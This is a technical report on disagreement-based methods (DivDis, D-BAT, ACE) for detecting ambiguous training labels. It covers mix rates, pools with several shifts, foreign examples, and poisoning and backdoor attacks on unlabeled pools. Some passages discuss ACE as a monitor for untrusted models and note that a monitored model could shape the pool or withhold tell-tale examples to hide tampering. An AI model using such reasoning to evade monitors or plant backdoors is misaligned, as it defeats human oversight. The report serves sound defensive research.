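| Best existing probe, AUC | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | within 0.01 of the probe | below the probe, well above the baselines |
| DivDis | between ACE and the baselines | between ACE and the baselines, further below ACE |

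Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing these scores with earlier ones, because the same probe had previously scored 0.95 and 0.86.

The results are encouraging for ACE, which came close to the best probe on one dataset without using inconsistencies between measurements, the probe's main source of information. The probe relies on some tampering attempts failing visibly, so ACE might be more useful against a system that always tampers successfully. However, the bound of 0.1 suited both datasets, so the experiments tested ACE only with roughly the right quota.

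The mix rate alone does not explain the DivDis results. The mix rate that best suits DivDis, calculated from the class shares, is about 0.5 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.39 on Generated Stories. The actual mix rate is further from this value on Diamond in a Vault, yet DivDis fell further behind ACE on Generated Stories. Generated Stories has only about 500 fake positives, which may have contributed, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

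Real tampering may also be much rarer. Roger and colleagues set the share of fake positives, and it is lower in two of their other datasets, at about 3% and 5% of the untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues did not report results on either dataset.

### What the user sees

If conflicting examples almost never appear in training, or if the weight or quota is too low, both heads usually fit the source labels and agree on nearly the whole pool, including the few cows on sand. The user sees the same agreement when the source data is unambiguous.

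Too much pressure or too large a quota produces false alarms instead. The user gets a long list of disagreements, most of them on ordinary photographs such as cows on grass. Some of these are easy to dismiss by eye, but a user checking programs or medical images may not be able to tell which disagreements matter.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fake positives are rare enough. Suppose a tampering detector catches 95% of fake positives and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and real positives make up 40% of the pool. If fake positives are 10% of the pool, 83% of the alarms are correct. That falls to 32% when fake positives are 1% of the pool, and to about 5% when they are 0.1%. The AUC is the same in all three cases, so a high AUC does not guarantee that most alarms are correct.

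Spurious disagreements can also mislead the second stage, in which the user labels a few examples to choose a head. Lee and colleagues usually request labels for the 16 pool examples on which the heads differ most. If only 2% of the disagreements are on conflicting examples and the ranking doesn't favor them, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 is conflicting. Labels for cows on grass cannot show which concept is right, because both concepts predict "cow". The head with fewer artificial errors will match more of these labels. With D-BAT, that is likely to be the first head, which was trained without any pressure to disagree. The user would then keep the background classifier because the 16 correct labels seem to support it.

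## Pools that contain several shifts at once

A pool collected in deployment usually differs from the source data in several ways. New photographs may show cows on sand, but they may also come from newer cameras or be compressed differently. A disagreement loss rewards heads for differing on the pool, whatever feature they use. If a second change allows more disagreement than the one the user cares about, the heads will tend to learn the second one.

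### Animal, background and camera

Suppose every cow in the source data was photographed on grass with a phone, and every camel on sand with a professional camera. Three concepts then fit all the source labels: animal, background and camera type.

In the pool, animal and background conflict on 5% of the photographs, and animal and camera on 45%. Suppose that the two kinds of conflict occur independently, that each concept splits the pool evenly, and that every conflict is equally common in both directions. A pool of 4,000 photographs then contains:

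| Which concept gives a different label from the other two | Number |
|---|---|
| None, all three agree | 2,090 |
| Camera | 1,710 |
| Background | 110 |
| Animal | 90 |

Two heads can learn only two of the three concepts. The next table gives the disagreement loss for each pair, assuming the heads are fully confident for DivDis and 99% confident for the other methods.

| What the heads learn | Share in conflict | DivDis (bits) | D-BAT (nats) | ACE, total bound 0.1 (nats) |
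|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 5% | 0.71 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Animal and camera | 45% | 0.007 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Background and camera | 45.5% | 0.006 | 2.1 | 0.04 |

All three losses are lower for a pair that includes the camera. They are nearly equal for the last two rows, so the network's inductive bias will probably determine whether the other head learns the animal or the background. If the background is simpler, neither head will classify by animal.

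Labeling a few examples would not reveal the problem. The background and camera heads disagree on 1,820 photographs, and the background head is right on 1,710 of them, or 94%. If the user labels 16 of these at random, about 15 labels will match the background head. The user will conclude that the camera was the misleading feature and keep a classifier that mislabels every cow on sand.

The disagreement between these heads reflects a real ambiguity in the source labels, which leave open whether the camera determines the class. The user gets a correct warning about cameras but none about backgrounds.

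With an ACE bound of 0.05 or less, all three pairs would have the same low loss, so the loss would no longer favor the camera, but it would not favor the animal and background pair either. The result would depend on where the heads happened to differ early in training and on which concepts the network learns easily. A user could easily set the bound too high, because the mix rate counts conflicts between any two concepts and is therefore 0.48 in this example. A user who estimated the mix rate correctly and set the bound just below it would rule out the animal and background pair.

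The disagreement between background and camera can be removed by keeping only photographs in which both point to the same label. This requires no animal labels, but the user has to suspect both the background and the camera beforehand. It leaves 2,180 photographs, of which 90 are conflicting, and the only disagreement left among the three concepts is between the animal and the other two. Limiting the pool to phone photographs instead would not solve the problem, because a camera head would label all of them cows and so disagree with a background head on about half. The class-balance term in DivDis would at least discourage a head from giving every photograph the same label.

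### Changes that people cannot see

Camera type is a plausible choice because image networks do pick up such traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the training images with the combination assigned to their class. As that share rose to high levels, the trained networks did worse on the original test images but better on test images recompressed in the same pattern, so they were using the compression to recognize the class.

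The networks' internal features also began to encode more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although only the compression settings had been tied to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that networks learn a broad family of low-level traces rather than one artifact.

Such correlations also occur without anyone adding them. Among roughly 40 million captioned web images with camera data, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stronger correlations between camera settings and caption topics made networks depend more on the camera when recognizing image content.

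These correlations were incomplete, and the experiments did not use disagreement methods. The experiments support the idea that a head could learn to classify by camera, but not that heads often do.

If a head did learn this, the user would find it hard to notice, because many of the disagreements would fall on ordinary-looking photographs of cows on grass, where a person sees nothing that could explain them. The user might reasonably dismiss these disagreements as artificial.

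Making the network less sensitive to camera traces before training the heads to disagree may help. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colors, blurring images and converting some to grayscale during training greatly reduced sensitivity to processing and camera traces. Correcting for one kind of trace also reduced sensitivity to others. In earlier work, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut strengthened another. That problem matters for any method aimed at several shortcuts, such as *MiMu* (2025), which is for transformer networks. In the cow and camel task, removing camera traces should leave the background as the main source of disagreement, though changing colors would also make grass and sand harder to tell apart.

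### More concepts than heads

An obvious response is to train more heads, since two heads can disagree in only two patterns and so cannot represent three concepts separately. With two classes, F concepts can give 2^F combinations of answers, and the concepts all agree in two of these. The other 2^F − 2 are patterns of disagreement, which makes 2 patterns for two concepts, 6 for three, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten.

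ACE has a general version with one head per concept and a quota for each pattern, but Daniels and colleagues prove their results only for two concepts and use two heads in all their experiments. The example above suggests why three concepts would be harder. If a total bound of 0.1 is split evenly over six patterns, each pattern must make up at least 1.7% of the pool. The two camera patterns meet this requirement at 21% each, but the two background patterns make up only 1.4% each and the two animal patterns 1.1% each. The bound therefore fails for four of the six patterns, even though the overall mix rate is nearly five times the assumed total.

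The total bound would have to be at most 0.0675 to hold for every pattern. ACE would then need at least 89 pool examples per batch for its rounding to give each pattern a quota of one. A pooled quota avoids this requirement, but the camera conflicts alone could fill that quota. Two of the three heads could then be identical without penalty.

A third D-BAT head has a different problem. Suppose the first two heads have learned to classify by the background and the camera. They agree on 2,180 photographs, and the disagreement loss rewards the third head for contradicting them on all of these. A head that classified by the animal would contradict them on only 90. On the other 2,090, the first two heads are right, so the disagreement loss rewards the third head for a wrong answer, and only the source labels discourage it.

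DivDis guides a third head somewhat better. That head's mutual information with the other two would total 0.72 bits if it learned the animal and 1.01 bits if it copied the background head, so DivDis favors learning the animal. However, an arbitrary rule independent of both heads would total zero bits, and a flexible network may be able to find one that still fits the source labels.

Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone does not guarantee an accurate head, even when there are very many heads. For a pool of N examples, they construct 2N − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half the pool, yet none labels more than half of it correctly. In a pool of four cow photographs, for example, one head calls all four camels, and six others each call a different pair cows and the remaining two camels. Any two of these seven heads agree on at most two photographs, and none gets more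 than two right. The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of binary sequences in which any two differ in at least half their positions, so it applies only to pool sizes for which such a code exists, such as powers of two.

This result shows that bad sets of heads exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them. Benoit and colleagues also tested whether trained heads follow regular rules or label the pool roughly at random. They trained two fresh networks on a head's labels and used the rate at which the two agreed on new images as an agreement score. On a CIFAR-10 task, D-BAT heads scored 0.82 and DivDis heads 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the intended labels and 0.63 for random labels on the pool. However, the heads' accuracy on the intended task was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, where chance is 50%.

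The heads had apparently learned rules that suit the network but differ from the one people intended. This makes the problem of several concepts look more serious, because a network may be able to learn far more regular rules than the few a person would think of.

Benoit and colleagues found that extra heads did not improve results on Waterbirds-CC. Each D-BAT head after the second had a worst-group accuracy of about 45%, so the best score never rose. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of objects in four visual styles, the best DivDis head's score fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five.

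They suspect that the DivDis loss becomes hard to minimize with many heads because it averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two nearly identical heads barely affect the average. Penalizing the most similar pair instead might work better. These tests also did not use pools with a known number of separate concepts, so they do not show whether a third head would help when a pool contains exactly three concepts.

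There is some evidence that disagreement could separate several features at once. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis heads relied on different input features on a three-dimensional version of their toy task. The data in that task are much simpler than photographs, where a network can also use combinations of many minor features.

### Telling the pool from the source

Some changes affect every pool example and no source example. For example, the app used to collect the pool might add a faint border to each photograph. No source photograph has this border, so it cannot predict source labels and is not a concept in the way that camera type is. But a head can still learn to disagree when the border is present.

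For example, the second D-BAT head could copy the first head's answer when there is no border and reverse it when there is one. It would fit the source labels as well as the first head does and disagree with it on the whole pool, so its disagreement loss would be close to zero. It would have learned to detect borders but nothing about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they write that a badly chosen pool "can introduce an additional shortcut".

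DivDis gives some protection against this rule because it penalizes mutual information, which is highest when two heads give exactly opposite answers. But a head could reverse its answers only on bordered photographs that are also dark. If half the pool is dark, and darkness is unrelated to the background, the mutual information is zero. To satisfy ACE, a head only needs to reverse its answers on enough bordered photographs to fill each quota.

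Earlier sections explained how source labels can keep a head from mislabeling an ordinary cow on grass in the pool. The border removes that restraint, and a short calculation shows how. Let p_S(x) be the probability density of a photograph x in the source data and p_T(x) its density in the pool. Suppose that the first head labels x correctly and with certainty. A completely flexible second D-BAT head then chooses the probability q of the correct label that minimizes

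−p_S(x) · log q − α · p_T(x) · log(1 − q),

which gives

q = p_S(x) / (p_S(x) + α · p_T(x)).

If x is 50 times as common in the pool as in the source data and α is 0.1, the head gives the correct label a probability of 17%. Lowering α to 0.0001 raises this to 99.5%. But if the border makes x impossible in the source data, p_S(x) is zero, so q is zero for any α above zero. A small α may still help in practice by slowing the head's progress toward this solution.

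Marchant and colleagues use a similar decomposition in their work on consistency. They rewrite the objective so that each input belongs to the source term or the pool term, depending on where it is more likely to occur, which lets them find the best prediction for each input separately. They don't discuss this shortcut, but the same reasoning implies that a sufficiently flexible head will disagree wherever the pool's density is high enough relative to the source's.

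Many benchmark pools are of little help in judging how often this happens. In the digit-and-photograph images, for example, the source data and the pool both combine pictures from the same two collections. An agreeing pool image looks like an ordinary source image, so there is no border between the two.

Measurement tampering is more realistic in this respect. Daniels and colleagues note that the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones even where no tampering occurred. They warn that heads could therefore consistently disagree on examples where the concepts agree. A head that should answer "no" to fake positives might instead answer "no" to difficult examples. ACE still came close to the best existing probe on one of the two datasets. A head that tracked only difficulty could not have done this unless difficulty also happened to separate real from fake positives, so the extra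 shift evidently didn't prevent ACE from finding a useful signal there.

For future work, Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal features on the source data and on the pool. This could keep the heads from using the border, but too strong a penalty would also remove the ambiguity they need to detect. The source data contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, so if the features preserve both animal and background, a cow on sand will always differ from the source data. To make the pool completely indistinguishable from the source, the network would have to discard at least one of the two, and then the heads could not separate them. A weaker penalty might suppress the border and keep the cows on sand distinct, but only if the border is easier to remove than that distinction.

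### The same pool with two different networks

When a pool contains several shifts, its suitability can also depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues built an experiment to demonstrate this. The intended task was to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups, with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer in one and the remaining five classes in the other.

They also took two unintended rules from an automated search for labelings that a given network learns consistently. One suited a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without built-in assumptions about images, and the other suited ResNet18, a standard image network. The source data were about 12,000 images on which the intended rule and both unintended rules agreed. An MLP trained by ERM on these images should therefore learn the MLP rule, and a ResNet18 should learn the ResNet rule.

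They then made two pools of about 24,000 images each. In one, the intended rule contradicted the MLP rule on every image and matched the ResNet rule on half. In the other, the two unintended rules swapped roles. The source data stayed the same. After training, D-BAT had the following accuracy on new images drawn from the same distribution as the pool:

| Pool | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule always contradicts the MLP rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
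| Intended rule always contradicts the ResNet rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the pool reversed which network did better, and the mix rates explain why. In the pool where the MLP did well, the mix rate between the intended rule and the MLP's first head should be 1, which is ideal for D-BAT. For ResNet18, the corresponding rate is 0.5, so a second head that contradicts the first everywhere is right about half the time. The measured 56.7% is not far above that.

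A user can't describe a pool that contains several shifts with a single mix rate, because the relevant rate depends on which unintended concept the first head learns, and that depends on the network.

The effect was weaker when Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer (ViT) in place of the MLP. The ViT scored 76.4% on its favorable pool and 68.1% on the unfavorable one, while ResNet18 fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. They compare their construction to an adversarial attack, because they chose the data with full knowledge of each network's preferences. The construction proves that a pool can favor one network over another, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary pools do so. They tested only D-BAT, although they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

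Their results on less contrived datasets also show large differences between networks. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% with a ResNet50 but only 22.7% with a ViT, both pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. On Office-Home, the ViT did better, with an average accuracy of 70.7% against the ResNet50's 55.9%. The comparison can't isolate the pool's effect because the two datasets differ in much more than their pools, but a network's performance on one task is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on another.

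### A pool from another hospital

The best evidence that DivDis can tolerate a broad shift comes from the tumor images in Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on 455,954 labeled images and 600,030 unlabeled ones from a hospital that did not contribute to the source data. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so nearly every pool image could differ from the source images in ways unrelated to tumors, and a head could easily learn to recognize the hospital.

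DivDis still reached 90.4% accuracy on the test set. The best of five other methods that use unlabeled data, NoisyStudent, scored 86.7%. CORAL and DANN, which try to make source and pool features alike, scored 77.9% and 68.4%. Lee and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. D-BAT has also improved on ERM with pools from other classes and hospitals, so the DivDis result is less likely to be a fluke.

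This is good evidence that a shift across the whole pool need not ruin the classifier the user selects. It is weaker evidence about detecting ambiguity, because the score describes only the selected head. One head could classify tumors accurately while the other disagreed with it based on staining or scanner differences. The user would select the accurate head and get a good score, but the disagreements would not show whether the tumor labels fit a second medically relevant concept. Checking that would require examining what the other head had learned, or measuring its accuracy on a known alternative concept, as Daniels and colleagues did on their datasets.

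## Contaminated and poisoned pools

Foreign examples, such as trucks among the cows and camels, can get into a pool by accident, and an adversary may add examples on purpose to make the method fail. Accidental contamination usually does little harm unless it makes up a sizable share of the pool. An adversary may need far less, because DivDis typically chooses between its heads using labels for only 16 pool examples.

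### Pools built from other classes

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with mismatched pools, which did not come from the test distribution. For the two-part images, they kept the digits 0 and 1 but joined them to pictures from classes outside the task, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. For the tumor images in Camelyon17, the pool came from a hospital that supplied neither the source nor the test data. For Office-Home, they trained on product images and clip art, tested on real-world photographs and used artistic images as the pool.

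| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, matched pool | D-BAT, mismatched pool | Gain over ERM that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| MNIST-FashionMNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% and 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | – |

Office-Home has two ERM scores because Pagliardini and colleagues reported a separate one for each comparison. D-BAT barely improved on ERM with either pool, so there was almost no gain for the mismatched pool to reduce.

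On Colored MNIST, D-BAT scored 90.2% with the matched pool and 90.1% with a mismatched pool of digits 5 to 9 in random colors. These scores come from different tasks, so their closeness doesn't show that D-BAT tolerates a mismatched pool. To create the mismatch, Pagliardini and colleagues removed digits 5 to 9 from the source and test data, which left five classes instead of ten. The easier task also raised ERM's score, from 12.3% to 27.1%.

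D-BAT's disagreement weight was tiny, so its Camelyon17 result is again hard to attribute to disagreement. Lee and colleagues reported 90.4% for DivDis with the same kind of mismatched pool. This is slightly above D-BAT's 88.8%, but each score varied by more than a percentage point between runs.

D-BAT could still learn from the mismatched two-part images, perhaps because only half of each image is foreign. Each one shows a 0 or a 1, so the digit concept has a correct answer even though the vehicle concept has none. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, but it may have some of the features that separate the two. If those features are unrelated to the digit, a head that relies on them will disagree with the digit head on about half the pool, as it would with real cars and trucks. Shirts and trousers probably vary more in the features that separate coats from dresses than frogs and cats do in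 the features that separate cars from trucks, which would fit the smaller loss of accuracy on the clothing images.

The second head could also have used a shortcut like the one in the border example, following the digit on familiar objects and reversing it on unfamiliar ones. Such a head would score about 50% on the test images, which contain only familiar objects. The 89.0% score on clothing is too high for this to be the main behavior there, but it could be on vehicles, where the score was 58.0%.

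These experiments replaced the whole pool, so they do not show what happens when 5% of an otherwise suitable pool is foreign. Pagliardini and colleagues also chose the better head using labeled validation images. For the two-part images, the validation set had the same random pairing as the test set, so the scores leave out any errors a user might make when choosing a head in the second stage.

Pagliardini and colleagues deliberately used foreign examples for another purpose, to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained four heads on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as the pool, and then tested the ensemble on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. Most of its predicted probabilities were below 0.7, whereas an ordinary ensemble gave many above 0.9. Accuracy on the familiar classes was nearly the same, at 91.2% compared with 92%. Disagreement about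 unfamiliar objects is useful for this purpose, but someone checking whether the source labels fit two concepts could mistake it for evidence that they do.

### How foreign examples enter each loss

We found no study of these methods that varied the share of foreign examples in a pool, so the calculation here is original to this report. It uses a pool of 1,000 photographs, of which 600 are agreeing, 100 are conflicting and 300 show trucks. It assumes that each head splits the pool evenly between the classes, that conflicts and opposite answers are equally common in both directions, and that the heads can recognize trucks and answer freely on them. As in earlier tables, the heads are fully confident for DivDis and 99% confident for the other methods.

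| What the heads use | Answers on trucks | DivDis (bits) | D-BAT (nats) | ACE, total bound 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and background | same | 1 | 3.92 | 9.2 |
| Background and background | opposite | 0.12 | 2.75 | 0.04 |
| Animal and background | same | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.04 |
| Animal and background | opposite | 0.03 | 2.36 | 0.04 |

DivDis scores the pool as a whole, so disagreement about trucks can substitute for disagreement about cows and camels. Two background heads that differ only on trucks reduce the loss from 1 bit to 0.12 bits without learning a new concept. If one of them then learned the animal concept, the loss would fall by only another 0.09 bits, compared with 0.47 bits if the heads had agreed on the trucks. The trucks therefore reduce how much learning the animal concept lowers the loss by about four fifths.

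A larger share of trucks reverses the incentive. Suppose trucks make up more than 45% of the pool, conflicting photographs still make up 10%, and the heads already disagree on every truck. Learning the animal concept would then raise the DivDis loss, because the heads would disagree on too much of the pool.

D-BAT adds up a separate loss for each example, so disagreeing on trucks does not lower the loss on the conflicting photographs. Learning the animal concept lowers the average loss by 0.39 nats whether or not the heads already disagree on the trucks. The trucks do dilute this reduction. Without them, the same 100 conflicting photographs would make up a seventh of the pool, and learning the animal concept would lower the average loss by 0.56 nats. A user could offset the dilution by raising the weight on disagreement. The trucks may still hurt D-BAT in practice, because if disagreeing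 on them is easy to learn, the network may learn that first and make little progress on the animal concept before training ends.

ACE is the most vulnerable of the three when the foreign share reaches its assumed bound. With a bound of 0.1, ACE needs 100 disagreements, and the 300 trucks can supply all of them. The last three rows of the table then have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the animal concept.

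The user would have to set the bound above 0.3, the share of trucks, to require any disagreement on photographs of cows and camels. The bound could not exceed 0.4, the combined share of trucks and conflicting photographs, without forcing artificial disagreement. A user who knew that 10% of the pool was conflicting would naturally set the bound at or below 0.1, which disagreement on trucks alone could satisfy.

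Trucks are also likely to enter the quota first, because the source labels do little to make the heads agree on them. The networks that Țifrea and colleagues trained fitted artificial labels on unfamiliar digits first. If ACE's heads behave the same way, they will differ on trucks early in training, and ACE will then reinforce those differences.

A small amount of contamination is much less of a problem. If trucks made up 2% of the pool, they could fill at most a fifth of an ACE quota of 10%, and other photographs would have to fill the rest.

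Trucks are also easy for a person to notice. A user who finds that most of the strongest disagreements are about trucks can remove the trucks and train again. Foreign examples among tissue images or computer programs may be much harder to recognize.

### Who can add examples to a pool

A search found no study that deliberately poisoned the pool of DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. The evidence about adversaries therefore comes from related methods and from calculations about these three.

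Outsiders can sometimes add examples to very large datasets. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues about LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two large collections of web images. An adversary could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired domains that the collection linked to. That is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. In a pool of 10,000 images, the same share would be one image, although an adversary might control a larger share if the pool came from a product's own users.

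*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes a realistic adversary for unlabeled data, who can insert a small set of examples but cannot see the true labels or change the model, the loss or the training settings. In the paper's black-box setting, the adversary also cannot access the model and has to practice on a substitute model trained on similar data. An outsider who contributes photographs to a DivDis pool would be in much the same position.

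Daniels and colleagues hope to use ACE to monitor untrusted models during deployment. An adversary's share of the pool could be far larger in that setting. If the pool consisted of a model's own actions, the model could influence every example in it.

### Diluting the pool or capturing the disagreement

An adversary who wanted to hide an ambiguity could lower the mix rate by adding agreeing examples. These would look ordinary, but they would have to make up 90% of the final pool to lower the mix rate from 0.1 to 0.01. If they made up only 1%, the mix rate would fall to 0.099.

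Withholding conflicting examples is much more efficient than adding agreeing ones, for anyone able to do it. If a pool of 10,000 examples contains 100 conflicting ones, removing 90 of these lowers the mix rate from 0.01 to about 0.001. Reaching the same rate by adding agreeing examples would take 90,000 of them. This matters most for monitoring, because a model that seldom misbehaves produces few conflicting examples.

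An adversary could also add examples on which the heads can easily differ, to try to make them disagree there instead of on the intended concept. This is a deliberate version of the truck problem, and its effect depends on the loss. To fill an ACE quota of 10%, the added examples would have to make up about 10% of the pool. For DivDis, the damage grows gradually. With a mix rate of 0.1, the incentive to learn the animal concept falls by about 3% if the added examples make up 0.2% of the pool, and by about 11% if they make up 1%. D-BAT's incentive falls only in proportion to how much the added examples dilute the pool.

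These figures assume that added examples affect training only through the average loss. Examples that are very easy to learn might have more influence early in training than their number suggests, and the calculation would not capture that.

### Attacks on the examples chosen for labeling

An adversary would need to corrupt fewer examples to attack the second stage than the first. In a pool of 10,000, the 16 examples that the user normally labels are only 0.16%. In the pool of 600,030 tissue images that Lee and colleagues used, they are less than 0.003%, well below the 0.01% that an adversary could have controlled in the large web collections. On the toy task and the digit-and-photograph images, DivDis used a single label, so one misleading example could have decided the outcome.

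When two heads give opposite answers on all 16 examples, each label supports exactly one of them, so an adversary would need nine labels that favor the wrong head. Correct labels limit what the adversary can do, because a genuine photograph of a cow on sand always supports the animal head. The adversary would need examples that the animal head gets wrong, or foreign examples that the labeler answers arbitrarily.

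The closest experiment is in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks unlabeled examples, a person labels them and the model trains on the results. The adversary planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the trained model give an answer the adversary chose. The poisoned images kept their correct labels, so the person labeling them would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers also altered the images to make the model more uncertain about them, and so more likely to request their labels.

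In one test on CIFAR-10, 0.5% of the pool was poisoned, and the model requested labels for 10% of the pool over ten rounds:

| How the model chose examples | Poisoned images chosen | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Highest uncertainty, measured by entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |

Attack success is the percentage of test images with the hidden pattern that were assigned to the adversary's class by the model. It reached 94% in the most successful setting, with at most 1% of the pool poisoned. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably fall, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. One of the two kinds of pattern that Zhi and colleagues tried was largely ineffective.

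This is good evidence that an adversary can exploit a predictable rule for choosing examples, but weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit DivDis, because the adversary in the experiment had full access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images using a different model, the selection rate and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. An adversary would have the same difficulty with DivDis, because the heads that rank the examples don't exist until they have trained on the pool.

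DivDis could also make the attack easier because its loss rewards the heads for disagreeing on the pool, including on any examples an adversary has added. Examples that are easy to disagree about might therefore rank highly without tuning to a particular model. None of these experiments tested this.

In active learning, the model trains on the labels it requests, so poisoned examples can teach it new behavior. DivDis uses the labels only to choose a head, so poisoned examples cannot add a backdoor to a head that doesn't already have one. But they can still make the user choose the wrong head, the background classifier.

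Lee and colleagues also describe choosing the examples at random, which gives an adversary much less influence. If 0.16% of the pool is poisoned, a random sample of 16 contains on average 0.03 poisoned examples. However, randomly chosen examples are less informative to label. At a mix rate of 0.01, a sample of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no conflicting examples.

### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

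Semi-supervised learning combines a small labeled dataset with a large unlabeled one. Researchers have tested attacks that poison only the unlabeled data, which matches the situation of a user with trusted source data and an untrusted pool.

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five backdoor attacks on FixMatch, a widely used semi-supervised method. The poisoned images made up 0.2% of the dataset, or about 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The two strongest attacks succeeded on 93.8% and 90.2% of test images carrying the hidden pattern. The other three succeeded on between 1% and 36%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94% throughout.

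Other work also finds that attacks can succeed with little poisoned data and that their success varies widely. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an earlier study that reached 97% success with 0.2% of the data poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) considers poisoning 0.08% to 5% of the data, or 40 to 2,500 images, and reports that the success of attacks with weak perturbations can vary significantly.

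*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) explains how such a small share can be enough. FixMatch assigns pseudo-labels, treating its own confident predictions on unlabeled images as if they were correct labels. Early in training, it labels the poisoned images with the adversary's chosen class. It then learns to recognize that class by the hidden pattern, which is simpler than the objects' real features.

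How much of this applies depends on the method. DivDis doesn't assign pseudo-labels, so it lacks this particular mechanism. D-BAT doesn't train a head on its own predictions either, but it pushes the second head to predict the opposite of the first. If the first head predicted the same class for all the poisoned images, training would consistently push the second to associate the pattern with the other class.

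ACE uses pseudo-labels only for the examples it selects. If 0.2% of the pool is poisoned, a batch of 64 contains 0.13 poisoned examples on average, and ACE selects about six examples from each batch. Poisoned examples would have a disproportionate influence if the heads disagreed on them unusually strongly.

The attacks also have a different goal from hiding an ambiguity. A backdoor adds one simple behavior to a model that otherwise works normally. To hide the animal concept, an adversary would have to stop the heads from learning from the conflicting photographs already in the pool. The 0.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much poison hiding the concept would take. It is more relevant to an adversary who wants to plant a backdoor in whichever head the user keeps.

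### Evidence from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation resembles disagreement methods more closely, because it uses labeled source data and unlabeled data from a new setting. The main poisoning experiment is in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021), which tested six methods. One of them, MCD, trains two classifiers to disagree on the unlabeled data while training their shared features to reduce that disagreement. In some cases, poisoning reduced accuracy in the new setting to almost 0%.

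However, the poison made up 10% of the labeled source data, and some of it had wrong labels. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE rely on source labels, which a poisoned pool would leave intact, so the drop to almost 0% is not evidence about poisoned pools.

The paper's theoretical examples are more relevant. Two of them share the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled new data, but have opposite true labels in the new setting. A method that sees only these data must give the same answer both times, so it is completely right in one case and completely wrong in the other. In a third example, two solutions fit the data equally well, but only one works in the new setting. Mehra and colleagues argue that a small amount of misleading information can tip a method toward the wrong solution.

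Disagreement methods are meant to handle this kind of ambiguity by returning both solutions. But when a pool has more than two concepts, several pairs of heads can have nearly the same loss, and a few added examples can change which pair scores best. In the earlier pool of 4,000 photographs with animal, background and camera concepts, background and camera gave different labels to 1,820 photographs, and animal and camera to 1,800. Adding 21 photographs on which only the animal concept gave a different label would make animal and camera the better pair for both DivDis and D-BAT. Adding a similar number on which only the background differed could reverse the order again. As before, the network's bias toward certain concepts would probably matter more than such a small difference in loss, but an adversary who knew that bias could better judge which pools were vulnerable to a few added examples.

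## Estimating and correcting the mix

A user with a new pool rarely knows its mix rate. They can estimate the rate and adjust the loss to match, or they can change the pool. Most ways of doing either require information that someone looking for an unknown ambiguity doesn't have, such as what the unintended concept is.

### Estimating the mix rate from ACE's validation loss

ACE's bound is an explicit setting, so a user can vary it. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE many times with different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out source and pool examples. The user then keeps the highest bound that does not raise this loss much.

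Because ACE averages its disagreement loss over the selected examples, a correct pair of heads has about the same loss at any bound that holds and a higher loss at any bound that doesn't. For a balanced pool with a true mix rate of 0.25, a correct pair that is 99% confident would have these losses:

| Assumed total bound | ACE disagreement loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 |
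| 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 |

Real curves should be less sharp, because each run trains new heads that can reduce the loss by disagreeing on examples where the concepts agree. The source labels limit this effect, since the validation loss also includes errors on held-out source examples.

The two kinds of conflict may not be equally common, so Daniels and colleagues vary both the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind. They then smooth the losses with a Gaussian density estimate. They report a very strong signal on the two synthetic image datasets, CIFAR-MNIST and FMNIST-MNIST, and a moderate signal on two other image datasets, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

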